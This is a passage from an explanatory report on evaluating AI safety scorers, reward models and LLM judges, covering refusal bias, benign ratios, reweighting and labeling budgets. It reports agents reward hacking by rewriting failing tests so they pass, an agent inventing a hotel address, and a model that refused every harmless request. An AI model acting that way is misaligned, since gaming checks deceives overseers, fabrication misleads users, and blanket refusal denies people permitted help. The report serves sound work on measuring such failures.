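| Safety share of the data | 25% of the main pairs | 24% of prompts | 41% of pairs |
| Safety share of the final score | 22% | 17% | 50% |

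On RMB, the ranking of the top judges depends on how much weight harmlessness gets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best on helpfulness, averaging 77.2% over pairs and lists against 72.7% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was best on harmlessness, with 74.8% against Claude's 64.1%, and came first overall. Claude would have beaten it if harmlessness had carried less than 29% of the weight. If harmlessness had carried only the 2% from the example above, it would barely have affected the result.

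Zhou and colleagues conclude that it is hard for a reward model to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness well, citing a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings among the top ten models. But selecting top models can by itself produce a negative correlation, because a model that is weak on one goal makes the list only if it is strong on the other. Across all 19 models on their leaderboard, with pairs and lists averaged, the rank correlation is about +0.67. Reward models that are better at judging one goal thus tend to be better at judging the other, even if the very best have to be chosen with one goal in mind.

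Testing on lists of answers also reveals weaknesses that testing on pairs misses. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 66.1% of RMB's harmlessness pairs right but only 29.9% of the lists, which is within the range for random scores. This may be partly because judges' own safety policies sometimes led them to give neutral answers about harmful content. On average, models scored 17.5% lower on lists than on pairs. List scores are more relevant to a developer who plans to pick one answer out of many, although whether either score predicts the results of training is a separate question.

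### Refusals and false alarms

Even a separate safety score can combine two opposite errors, favoring harmful answers and favoring unnecessary refusals. In some of RewardBench's safety pairs, the request is dangerous, and a refusal should score higher than a harmful answer. In others, the request only sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and the helpful answer should score higher than a refusal.

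Lambert and colleagues found both types of model. UltraRM-13b preferred the refusal in only 18% of pairs about dangerous requests and 21% of pairs about offensive ones, but preferred the helpful answer in 94.8% of pairs about harmless requests. Model D's 30% is therefore plausible. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the opposite tendency. It preferred the refusal in 93% of the dangerous pairs and 83% of the offensive ones, but preferred the helpful answer in only 41.6% of the harmless ones.

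The refusal should win in 490 of the benchmark's 740 safety pairs, and the helpful answer should win in the other 250. A scorer that always preferred refusals would get 66% of these pairs right without judging any request. Such a scorer is something like a do-nothing program for pairs. It does well because one type of response wins more often than the other, even though the order of the responses gives it no advantage.

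The published safety averages seem to give refusals even more weight. Two groups of pairs come from XSTest, a dataset for detecting excessive refusals. The paper lists 154 pairs where the model should refuse and 250 where it should respond, but the averages match the group scores only if these counts are switched. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score 79% with the switched counts. With the listed counts, Qwen's safety average would fall from 76.3 to 71.2, and UltraRM's would rise from 54.3 to 58.0. The apparent error therefore favors Qwen, the cautious model, by almost nine points relative to UltraRM, the permissive one.

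Each safety item in RewardBench 2 has one correct response, which declines the request at least in part, and three incorrect ones that comply. A reward model that always preferred refusals could therefore get nearly every safety item right. The safety score may be a good measure of whether a model recognizes unsafe compliance, but it doesn't measure how often the model would penalize a helpful answer to a harmless request.

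Malik and colleagues also had trouble finding enough bad responses, because most recent language models refused correctly. They added weaker models, including one chosen for its low safety, and used instructions that made models comply with harmful requests. The unsafe responses in the test may therefore differ from the rare ones that a good model produces on its own. In the factuality domain, reward models were worse at detecting natural errors than errors that another model had been told to insert. If the same is true of safety, the test could overstate how well reward models catch the failures that matter in use.

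Scores also vary widely across RMB's 12 harmlessness scenarios. In scenarios involving sex, some leading models got more than 70% right and others did worse than chance. All of the leading models did poorly on privacy and intellectual property. Privacy makes up only 317 of the 7,064 harmlessness pairs, about 4.5%, so a model could get every privacy pair wrong and still have a respectable harmlessness score. The privacy pairs come from only 40 prompts, so they provide less independent evidence than 317 pairs from different prompts would.

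### Scores from different prompts

Suppose a reward model scores the good answer to one prompt 3 and the bad answer 2. On another prompt, it scores the good answer 1 and the bad answer 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But any threshold low enough to pass the good answer that scored 1 also passes the bad answer that scored 2, so even the best threshold misclassifies one of the four answers.

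Nothing in the usual training loss prevents this. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, and so does adding a different constant for each prompt:

new score(prompt, response) = old score(prompt, response) + c(prompt)

The c(prompt) term cancels out whenever the two responses share a prompt. A reward model could therefore score every response about cooking above every response about explosives, including good refusals, without changing its loss or pairwise accuracy. Real reward models may score more consistently across prompts, because they process similar prompts in similar ways, but the training data don't require it.

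The term is explicit in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The method treats the language model itself as an implicit reward model, with this score:

score = β × log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the original model) + β × log Z(prompt)

Here β is a constant, and Z depends on the prompt but not on the response. Lambert and colleagues can ignore Z when they rank two responses to the same prompt, because it cancels, but anyone comparing responses to different prompts on this reward scale has to account for it.

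How much this matters depends on how widely baseline scores vary between prompts, compared with the gap between good and bad answers. Suppose the benign answer to each prompt always scores exactly one point higher than the failure, and the baselines follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. Pairwise accuracy is 100%, but AUROC across prompts is only 76%. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the benign answers catches only 9% of the failures. If the standard deviation is halved, a threshold with the same false-positive rate catches 37%. This affects someone who uses the scores to block unsafe answers, but not someone who picks the best of several answers to one prompt. No single threshold can fully separate the failures from the benign answers.

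Pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between two scores. A lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of 5, although the Bradley–Terry formula turns them into preference probabilities of 50.2% and 99.3%. A narrow win can disappear after a small change in wording. Malik and colleagues describe two benchmarks that build on RewardBench to test for this: reWordBench adds typos and paraphrases, and RM-Bench varies style and length.

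One benchmark includes questions with several correct answers and checks the size of the differences between scores. For example, one prompt asks for a color of the rainbow. The scorer has to rank every correct color above every wrong answer, and it gets further credit if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If it gives "red" 5 points, "green" 1 point and a wrong answer 0, it ranks the answers acceptably but misses the further credit, because "green" is only 1 point above the wrong answer and 4 points below "red". This test is stricter than accuracy on pairs, but it still compares only answers to the same prompt.

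Another problem is that judges that rate one response at a time from 1 to 10 often give several responses the same rating. On the domains with one correct answer, RewardBench 2 gives half a point if the correct response ties with one other for the top rating, a third for a three-way tie, and a quarter for a four-way tie. A judge that gives everything a 7 therefore scores 25%, the same as guessing. Under RewardBench's stricter rule for pairs, that judge would score zero.

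### Rule Based Rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI started with a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. The training data contained no requests for unsafe content, so a test set drawn from the same data would have had no safety pairs. Accuracy on that test set would not have measured how the model ranks refusals against harmful answers.

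To test this, the researchers generated four responses to each prompt that called for a firm refusal. One was an ideal refusal, two were refusals with flaws such as judgmental language, and one contained the forbidden content. The histograms of the reward model's scores for the three types overlapped so much that the scores did not separate even the ideal refusals from the forbidden answers.

To fix this, the researchers added a second score, based on rules, to the helpfulness score. A language model answers yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it apologizes, judges the user or contains forbidden content. The second score is a weighted sum of the resulting probabilities. The researchers fit the weights with a loss that penalizes any pair in which the better response doesn't lead by at least one point. With the rules added, the histograms separated and were in the right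 order.

The histograms don't show, however, that one threshold would work for every prompt. Because baseline scores can differ between prompts, Mu and colleagues subtracted the score of the ideal response from the scores of the other three before plotting them. This makes it easier to see whether the model ranks responses to the same prompt correctly, but it also removes the differences between prompts that would make a single threshold unreliable. A system screening a live answer can't make the same adjustment, because it has no ideal response to subtract.

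To judge single outputs, the researchers used the answers to the yes-or-no questions instead of the total reward. They set thresholds for these answers using 518 responses they had labeled themselves. A question such as "does this response contain forbidden content?" means the same thing on every prompt, so it is a better basis for a common threshold than a score learned from comparisons.

Mu and colleagues also report how often the combined score ranked a worse response above the ideal one. They separate prompts that call for a firm refusal, prompts that call for a gentle refusal (such as requests about self-harm), and prompts that the model should answer. The table gives these error rates for the smallest and largest language models they used to answer the questions.

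| Correct behavior | Error rate with smallest model | Error rate with largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Firm refusal | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Gentle refusal | 23.2% | 0.5% |
| Answer the request | 32.7% | 1.5% |

The smallest model's average error rate, weighted by the number of test prompts of each kind, is about 19%. This average overstates its error rate on firm refusals and greatly understates its error rate on harmless requests. Gentle refusals have little effect on the average because they make up only 9% of the test prompts. The largest model's error rate on gentle refusals is 0.5%, with a standard error just as large, so the data don't show which kind of refusal it handles better.

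### Preference labels that miss safety

All the figures so far measure agreement with the labels, but the people and language models that provide the labels can prefer the wrong response. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators favored responses that gave users at risk of self-harm the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped users in other regions. A reward model trained on these choices could repeat the mistake and still score well when tested on other choices by the same people.

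The labels in RMB come from GPT-4, which rated each response from 1 to 5. Zhou and colleagues asked three people to compare the responses in a sample of pairs, and the labels agreed with the human judgments 78.0% of the time on harmlessness. For RewardBench, the figure was 89.1%. RMB's task is harder because some of its pairs contain two harmless responses, one better than the other. But GPT-4o's pairwise accuracy on harmlessness was 81.4%, higher than the human agreement with the labels. Differences of a few points between models may therefore partly reflect how closely each model agrees with GPT-4. GPT-4o may have an advantage because it is a later model from the same company.

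A reward model can also learn the wrong lesson from labels that are each correct. Mu and colleagues asked annotators to collect varied responses to safety-related prompts, but did not at first specify how often a harmless request should come with a bad refusal. Only a third of the harmless requests had one. The data ended up with three times as many examples of refusals ranked high as ranked low. A rule that always favored refusals would have been correct on three-quarters of these examples.

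Safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data, yet the model gave needless refusals almost the same average score as helpful answers. A language model trained with these scores refused every harmless request in the evaluation and got a perfect score for safety. The researchers corrected the data by replacing one of the worse responses to every harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50. When they trained a new reward model on the corrected data and used its scores, the language model no longer refused everything. Checking the original labels one by one would not have revealed the problem, because the fault was that refusals too rarely appeared as the worse response.

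## What changes when evaluators set the share of failures themselves?

At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample of 500 outputs contains about five failures, too few to measure how many a scorer catches. Evaluators therefore often build an enriched test set, where they deliberately make failures more common than in actual use. The benign ratio is the share of benign cases they include in this set.

Evaluators and developers can also set the share of failures among the outputs a judge reads together, or among the examples used to train a detector, as happened with the refusals in OpenAI's data. These choices have different effects but are easy to confuse.

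| Where the ratio is set | Verdict on a given output | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | Stays the same | Accuracy, precision and F1 change, but sensitivity and specificity don't |
| Group that a judge reads together | Can change | Any of them can change |
| Examples that a detector learns from | Can change | Any of them can change |

### The test set

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognize unsafe behavior in records of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Nobody attacks the agents in these records. In one, a tool fails to return a hotel's address and the agent makes one up. The main test set is synthetic and has 400 unsafe records and 136 safe ones, so 75% are failures.

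The researchers then drew 136 of the unsafe records at random, combined them with the 136 safe ones and recalculated the results. They did this with five random seeds and averaged the figures. The table shows the results for some of the models and for a program that flags every record.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy, 75% unsafe | Accuracy, 50% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 75.7% | 84.5% | 82.2% |
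| Kimi-K2.5 | 83.0% | 84.6% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8% | 88.2% | 78.9% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.5% | 59.6% | 78.9% | 73.2% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen-7B | 95.8% | 7.4% | 73.3% | 51.8% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.3% | 100% | 25.6% | 50.2% |
| Flag everything | 100% | 0% | 74.6% | 50.0% |

The models behaved the same way in both columns, because the researchers only left out some of the verdicts. The size of each change follows from the formula for accuracy:

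change in accuracy = change in prevalence × (sensitivity − specificity)

Kimi's accuracy is nearly the same on the main set and the balanced ones because its two rates are almost equal. AgentDoG-Qwen-7B, a specialized safety model, flags nearly everything, and its accuracy is more than 21 points lower on the balanced sets. ShieldGemma-9B, another safety model, passes nearly everything and gains almost 25 points. The two safety models are 48 points apart on the main set but less than two points apart on the balanced sets, where both do about as well as random guessing. If 1% of the examples were failures, the same rates would give ShieldGemma an accuracy of 99.0% and AgentDoG an accuracy of 8.2%.

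After balancing, Kimi overtakes Claude Sonnet for first place, and DeepSeek-R1 falls from third to seventh on accuracy. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, which tie on the main set, end up almost nine points apart. Wang and colleagues still conclude that the rankings stay largely consistent.

The five random draws weren't strictly necessary, because balanced accuracy on all 536 records is within about one point of the resampled figures for the general-purpose models with published rates. The draws also can't reduce the uncertainty about the safe records, because the same 136 appear every time. Specificity measured on 136 records has a standard error of three or four points, so Kimi's lead of about two points over Claude Sonnet could easily be chance.

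Changing the ratio leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged only if the failures and benign cases stay the same in kind. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues cut off each unsafe record just after the first risky action and added an equal number of partial safe records. Claude Sonnet's accuracy was 66.9%, about 18 points below its result on the main set. The ratio accounts for only about two of those points, since Sonnet scored 82.2% on balanced sets of complete records. Most of the drop came from its sensitivity, which fell from 87.5% to 40.3%. Incomplete records are harder to judge, and reweighting the original results could not have predicted how much harder.

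The test set can also affect a scorer indirectly, if developers use it to choose a threshold or a prompt. The most accurate rule on that set is to flag a score whenever more failures than benign cases receive it. With 400 failures and 136 benign cases, this includes scores that are only about a third as common among failures as among benign cases. If 1% of cases were failures, a score would have to be 99 times as common among failures as among benign cases to justify flagging it. HINTBench used a prompt in which general-purpose models were to lean toward "unsafe" when in doubt. This reduces accuracy only slightly when three-quarters of the records are unsafe, but could reduce it a great deal in ordinary use.

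### The group that a judge reads together

A judge that reads several outputs at once can compare them, so its verdict on one may depend on the others. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, using a benchmark called TRACE (not the safety benchmark of the same name mentioned earlier). It contains 517 records of an AI agent working on a coding task with a user. In 268 of them, the agent commits a reward hack, meaning it exploits how success is measured instead of solving the problem, for example by rewriting a failing test so that it always passes. The other 249 are benign.

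The researchers showed language models these records in groups of one, five or ten, with benign ratios of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9. They took the grouping from a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. The models had to decide which records contained a hack and describe what the agent had done wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, with a detection rate of 45% on single records and 63% in groups. The paper defines the detection rate as macro-F1, which changes with the mix of cases, but its introduction presents the 63% as the share of all hacks that the model detects.

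The 45% is hard to interpret because it is a macro-F1 score. On the full set of 517 records, a coin toss would get about 50%, while a judge that never raised a false alarm but caught only one hack in eight would get 45%. If that judge's behavior stayed the same, its macro-F1 would be 33% at a benign ratio of 0.25, 46% at 0.5 and 59% at 0.9. If the 63% came mostly from groups with few hacks, much of the apparent gain from 45% could therefore come from the higher benign ratio.

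Some of the improvement is probably real. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single records but missed most of the hacks, and in groups of ten its performance rose by 34 points, more than any other model's. For a judge that raises no false alarms, going from the full set's mix to 90% benign records would raise macro-F1 by at most about 15 points, so the rest of the gain would have to come from different verdicts. Sensitivity and the false positive rate for each group size would show how many more hacks the models caught and how many more false alarms they raised.

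Deshpande and colleagues report the effect of the benign ratio with a different measure, the match rate. It is also a macro-F1 score, but it measures how well the judge's description fits the true type of hack, and it covers only the hacks that the judge detected. The match rate rose for every model as the benign ratio went from 0.25 to 0.9, and the researchers conclude that benign records help a judge detect hacks.

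The match rate can't establish this because it excludes the hacks that the judge missed. In a simplified example with 100 hacks, one judge flags the 10 most obvious and describes 8 correctly, a match rate of 80%. Another flags 60 and describes 42 correctly, a match rate of 70%. The second judge correctly describes about five times as many hacks despite its lower match rate. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. One passage gives GPT-5.2's match rate on single records as 61%, while another gives a range of 35% to 41% for all models.

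The judge's instructions were to compare the records and look for "outliers", which may explain part of the rise. In a group of ten with a benign ratio of 0.9, the single hack is the outlier. At 0.25, seven or eight of the ten are hacks, so a judge looking for the odd one out could pick a benign record.

A group with exactly one hack is also easier to handle than the groups a judge would usually get in use. Suppose a judge always flags the most suspicious record out of ten and always ranks a hack first if there is one. At a benign ratio of 0.9, each group of ten has one hack, so the judge makes no mistakes. But if 10,000 outputs contain 100 failures and arrive in random groups of ten, about 904 of the 1,000 groups contain no failures. The same judge would raise a false alarm in each of those, so fewer than 10% of its flags would be correct. At size ten, every benign ratio the researchers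 tested puts at least one hack in the group, so the results don't measure how often a judge would flag a group that has none.

The records also limit how far the results apply to real systems. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all of them, using one prompt for hacks and another for benign work, so the two kinds may differ in style as well as in honesty. A judge could notice such differences more easily when it sees ten records side by side. Three software engineers reviewed the records and accepted about 81%, which makes obviously unrealistic ones less likely but doesn't rule out subtle patterns. Each record is a separate invented scenario, whereas the training method that inspired the groups compares attempts at the same task.

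A cleaner test would keep one case fixed and change only the cases shown with it. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on requests for refunds and similar claims. The researchers gave a language model a written policy, a borderline request and three past cases. When they left out the decisions on the past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request 26 percentage points less often if those cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial, perhaps because a borderline request looks weaker beside strong ones.

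If benign neighbors have the same effect on a safety judge, they will make it flag more hacks, but also more benign outputs. The DeepSeek results fit this. The effect was about 25 points on requests that human annotators would have approved and 23 points on those they would have denied, so the model had become stricter without getting better at telling the two kinds of request apart. This evidence is weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two effects runs from about −25 to +24 points, and the model had given inconsistent answers on all the requests. But it is a good reason to ask for false positive rates before concluding that benign neighbors improve detection.

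### Training on few or no failures

The share of failures in a training set can change what a detector learns. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied methods for eliciting a language model's existing knowledge of whether something is true or safe, without human labels for the task. Researchers want such methods for tasks that people can't reliably judge, but without labels nobody can check how many failures the training set contains.

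One of these methods, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), shows how an unbalanced training set can do harm. Suppose the question is whether a sequence of computer commands looks suspicious. The method works as follows:

1. It gives the model each sequence twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and records the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text.
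2. It subtracts the average activations for all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and does the same for "no". This should remove the effect of the word itself.
3. It searches for a direction in the remaining numbers along which the two versions of each sequence get confident, opposite scores.

If half the sequences are malicious, "yes" is true half the time, so the averages for "yes" and "no" contain little information about truth. If every sequence is safe, "yes" is always false and "no" is always true, so subtracting the averages should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words.

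Canavan and colleagues tested this on sequences of ten commands, using training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. They measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on the ratio of safe to unsafe test cases, so that ratio can't explain any change in the scores. With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, only one of the methods that work without labels for the task scored above 0.75. That method, easy-to-hard generalization, learns from labeled examples of a much simpler task, here statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter version. It never trains on the command sequences, so the share of safe ones in the training set doesn't affect its score.

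The limit of 0.75 doesn't by itself show how much harm the imbalance did, since CCS reached only about 0.75 with the smaller model even on balanced data. The results on grade-school math are clearer. CCS and a similar method did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct than when half were. When all the solutions were incorrect, both methods did as well as on balanced data or better. The researchers call this surprising, and it means the argument about averages is at best incomplete, since it predicts the same damage in both cases. A developer whose system rarely fails is closer to the first case, where the methods did worse.

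Labels make an unbalanced training set easier to use. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) retrained a version of Llama Guard to recognize unsafe prompts written in Taiwan. They trained one version on data that was 7.2% unsafe and another on data that was half unsafe, then tested both on the same 665 prompts, 20% of which were unsafe.

| | Trained on 7.2% unsafe | Trained on 50% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
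| Training prompts | 16,267 | 2,336 |
| Unsafe test prompts caught | 125 of 133 (94.0%) | 128 of 133 (96.2%) |
| False alarms | 1 of 532 (0.2%) | 5 of 532 (0.9%) |

Chu and colleagues emphasize that the false positive rate is about five times lower with the unbalanced data, and suggest that training on a realistic mix helps a model avoid flagging too much. But the published rates work out to four fewer false alarms and three more missed failures, and differences this small could easily be chance.

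The two training sets also differ in size, not just in ratio. Both have about 1,168 unsafe prompts, but the unbalanced set has about 15,100 safe ones and the balanced set only 1,168. The version trained on the unbalanced set may raise fewer false alarms simply because it was trained on 13 times as many safe prompts. The researchers could have separated this effect from that of the ratio by keeping all the safe prompts and giving the unsafe ones more weight in training.

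The 7.2% is partly a choice, although the paper describes it as the natural distribution. Nearly half of the unsafe prompts in the full dataset came from a language model that the researchers used to turn harmless prompts into harmful ones. Most of the others came from an online forum. In the chatbot logs, human annotators found only 48 unsafe prompts among 21,012 distinct ones, or 0.2%. The true rate may be higher, because they read only the 930 prompts that automatic filters had picked out. Even if a dataset has a realistic share of failures, those failures may not resemble the ones that occur in real use.

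Both versions of TWGuard learned from more than 1,000 labeled failures, so even the one trained on the unbalanced set had plenty of examples. A detector trained without labels on 99% safe data has few failures to learn from and isn't told which examples they are. The number of labeled failures probably matters more than their percentage of the data.

### Examples in a judge's prompt

A developer can also put a few graded answers in a judge's prompt as examples, without training the judge. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested whether the mix of verdicts in these examples affects new verdicts. The judge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos by comparing them with reference answers. It graded the same 200 answers from each of two datasets while the researchers changed only the four examples. Human annotators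 had accepted 56.5% of the answers in the first dataset, NExT-QA, and 63.5% in the second, MSVD-QA.

In the paper, a false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts, which is a missed failure in this report. Sensitivity below is therefore the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected, calculated from the paper's error counts.

| Examples shown | NExT-QA: accepted | Sensitivity | Specificity | MSVD-QA: accepted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
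|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0% | 62% | 73% | 64.0% | 58% | 76% |
| 2 and 2, first set | 55.5% | 54% | 63% | 61.5% | 52% | 69% |
| 2 and 2, second set | 55.0% | 62% | 68% | 66.0% | 56% | 79% |
| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0% | 24% | 94% | 83.0% | 29% | 90% |

With mostly accepted examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than the annotators' on the first dataset and 19.5 points higher on the second. With mostly rejected examples, it stayed within two points of theirs. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. On NExT-QA, accuracy with mostly accepted examples was 63.5%, between the 59.0% and 65.5% of the two balanced sets, even though the judge had gone from catching more than half of the wrong answers to catching about a quarter.

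Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept, so accepted examples strengthen that tendency while rejected ones only offset it. This would fit the judges that accepted almost all student feedback in the study by Jain and colleagues. But the tendency doesn't appear with balanced examples, where the judge's acceptance rate was sometimes slightly above the human rate and sometimes slightly below it. Ahmad and colleagues also didn't record the probabilities the judge gave each verdict, which could have tested the explanation directly.

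The finding that only one direction matters needs more evidence, because it rests on one small judge and one skewed set of examples in each direction. The set with mostly accepted examples also had a different mix of question types, though the researchers argue this is unlikely to explain such a large effect. A prompt with no accepted examples might still make the judge too strict.

Yao and colleagues also found that labels had a strong effect. When they changed the recorded decisions in all three past cases from "deny" to "approve", approval of the new request rose by 42 points for DeepSeek and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna on paraphrases of real policies. This compares all denials with all approvals, so it doesn't show whether denials lower approval as much as approvals raise it. The past cases were also near-copies of the request. In a separate run with DeepSeek, the effect fell from 43 points to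 9 when the cases resembled a different request under the same policy.

If a developer chose examples to match ordinary use, almost all of them would be acceptable answers, and a skew in that direction made the judge miss failures. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the verdicts and averaging results over at least four sets of examples. When they used only one example at a time, measured accuracy on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% depending on the example. Part of that spread came from the model that wrote the answers, because it was also given the examples.

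### What a report should state

A report should give the numbers of failures and benign cases in the test set, in any group of cases that a judge reads together, and in the detector's training examples. Words such as "balanced" and "natural" are not enough. For example, the HINTBench paper calls its 400 unsafe and 136 safe records "a balanced final set", perhaps because the researchers balanced the types of risk.

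If a test set's results include sensitivity and specificity, readers can calculate accuracy at any other share of failures without anyone rerunning the scorer. Reporting the main result at two or more shares, including one close to ordinary use, shows when a ranking depends on how common failures are.

Readers can't do this calculation for groups and learning examples, because the error rates may change with the ratio. The evaluator has to run the scorer at several ratios and test it on the same outputs each time. Tests of groups should include some with no failures. Tests of training data should vary the ratio and the number of failures one at a time, keeping the other fixed.

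Much of this fits in a sentence or two. For TWGuard, a report could state that the model was trained on about 1,168 unsafe and 15,100 safe prompts, then tested on 133 unsafe and 532 safe ones, classified one at a time, and that it caught 125 unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged one safe prompt. It could add that the version trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts caught 128 and wrongly flagged five.

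## How is a failure-rich test sample converted to real-world rates?

Adjusting results from an enriched test set to match real-world prevalence takes little arithmetic. But enrichment can leave too few benign cases to measure false alarms well, and the adjusted results hold only if the test cases resemble real ones.

### Random samples and the rule of three

A random sample needs no conversion, because each kind of output already appears about as often as it does in use. The trouble is that it may contain no failures. If failures occur at a rate p, the chance that n random outputs include none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives:

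95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

500 random outputs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.6%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 random outputs without a failure.

Drug researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature first discussed it in 1975. The limit it gives can be far above the true rate because the trial was small. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against treating zero observed events as zero risk, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

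The rule also applies to a scorer's errors. A scorer that flags none of 500 benign test cases could still have a false positive rate of 0.6%, or about 59 false positives among the 9,900 benign outputs in the running example. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign cases without a false positive.

A random sample with only a few failures gives an imprecise estimate of their rate. With k failures, the standard error is roughly 1/√k of the estimated rate, so reducing it to 10% of the rate takes about 100 failures. Finding that many means labeling about 10,000 outputs if 1% are failures, or about a million if 1 in 10,000 are.

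### Weighting cases by their chance of selection

Suppose a developer has a log of a million outputs, of which 10,000 are failures, and picks 500 failures and 500 benign cases at random. Each failure had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, and each benign case 1 in 1,980. To undo the enrichment, the developer counts each sampled failure as 20 outputs and each sampled benign case as 1,980. This is inverse-probability weighting, and the usual formula for it is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952:

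estimated total = sum over sampled cases of (value ÷ chance of selection)

The estimate is right on average because a case with a 1 in 20 chance of selection enters only one sample in 20, but counts 20 times when it does. But a case with no chance of selection never counts, however many samples the developer draws.

When each class has a single chance of selection, the stratified form is simpler. Each class gets a weight equal to its share in use divided by its share of the test set. At 1% prevalence, failures get 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 and benign cases get 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. Benign cases still count 99 times as much as failures, but the weights now add up to 1,000, the size of the test set. For Model A, the expected results are:

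| | Test set | Weight | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 100 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Failures missed | 400 | 0.02 | 8 |
| False alarms | 5 | 1.98 | 9.9 |
| Benign cases passed | 495 | 1.98 | 980.1 |

Precision is 95% on the test set, but 2 / 11.9 = 17% after reweighting, the same as in the running example.

The 17% precision estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only five false alarms. Five in 500 is consistent with an actual false positive rate between 0.3% and 2.3% (the 95% confidence interval). Over that range, precision falls from 38% to 8%, so even after labeling 1,000 cases, the developer can't tell whether about one flag in three is correct or one in 12. Model B would produce about 20 false alarms on the same test set, so the range for its precision is narrower, from 12% to 25%.

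The weights also depend on the prevalence, which the developer can't estimate from the test set because the evaluator chose its share of failures. Model A's precision is 9% if the true prevalence is 0.5% and 29% if it is 2%. The developer needs a separate estimate of prevalence from a random sample, or from one with known selection probabilities.

### Dividing the labeling budget

The best split between failures and benign cases depends on the figure the developer wants. For precision, the useful quantity is the variance of the logarithm of the odds that a flag is correct. It is approximately:

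(1 − sensitivity) / (failures × sensitivity) + (1 − false positive rate) / (benign cases × false positive rate)

With 500 failures and 500 benign cases, the failures contribute 0.008 to the variance for Model A and the benign cases contribute 0.198, or 96% of the total. Moving labels from failures to benign cases therefore reduces the variance. The table shows the share of failures in the sample that gives the smallest error for a fixed number of labels, assuming a label costs the same for either class and the developer knows the prevalence is 1%.

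| Figure to estimate | Best share of failures, Model A | Best share of failures, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in use | 4% | 2% |
| Precision in use | 17% | 9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 67% |

No single test set is best for all three metrics. With 17% failures, about 690 labels would measure Model A's precision as well as 1,000 labels split equally between failures and non-failures, but that test set would contain too few failures to measure balanced accuracy well.

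The calculation needs the error rates that the developer is trying to measure, so the developer has to draw a small pilot sample first. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) describes a method that also updates the sampling plan as labels come in. It uses a model's guess at each item's label and a chosen performance measure to favor items whose labels would most reduce the error in the estimate. The method is meant for tasks with as few as one rare case per million ordinary ones. In experiments, its average error was lower than that of existing methods with the same number of labels.

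It is often unrealistic to assume that failure labels and benign labels take equal work to obtain. If the only way to find failures is to read random outputs, then at 1% prevalence each failure takes about 100 labels to find, and the 99 benign labels are obtained along the way. An enriched test set saves work only if failures are already available or a low-effort method can identify likely ones.

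The scorer's own flags are one way to find likely failures. The developer can run Model A on real outputs and label 500 that it flagged, rather than sampling by true class. About 84 would be failures, giving a confidence interval for precision of about 14% to 20%. This is much narrower than before, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the prevalence.

This doesn't solve the problem of missed failures, which are rare among the outputs that Model A passes. Labeling 500 of those outputs would find about four. That count is consistent with anywhere from 22 to 201 missed failures per 10,000 outputs, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 9% to 48%. A developer who wants to estimate both precision and sensitivity should label mostly passed outputs, preferably the more suspicious ones.

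### Using scores to choose what to label

The image-sharing platform Pinterest makes this conversion every day to estimate how much of what its users see breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. It measures prevalence over views instead of items, so a violation seen by a million people counts a million times as much as a violation seen by one.

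The system gives each item a sampling weight:

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

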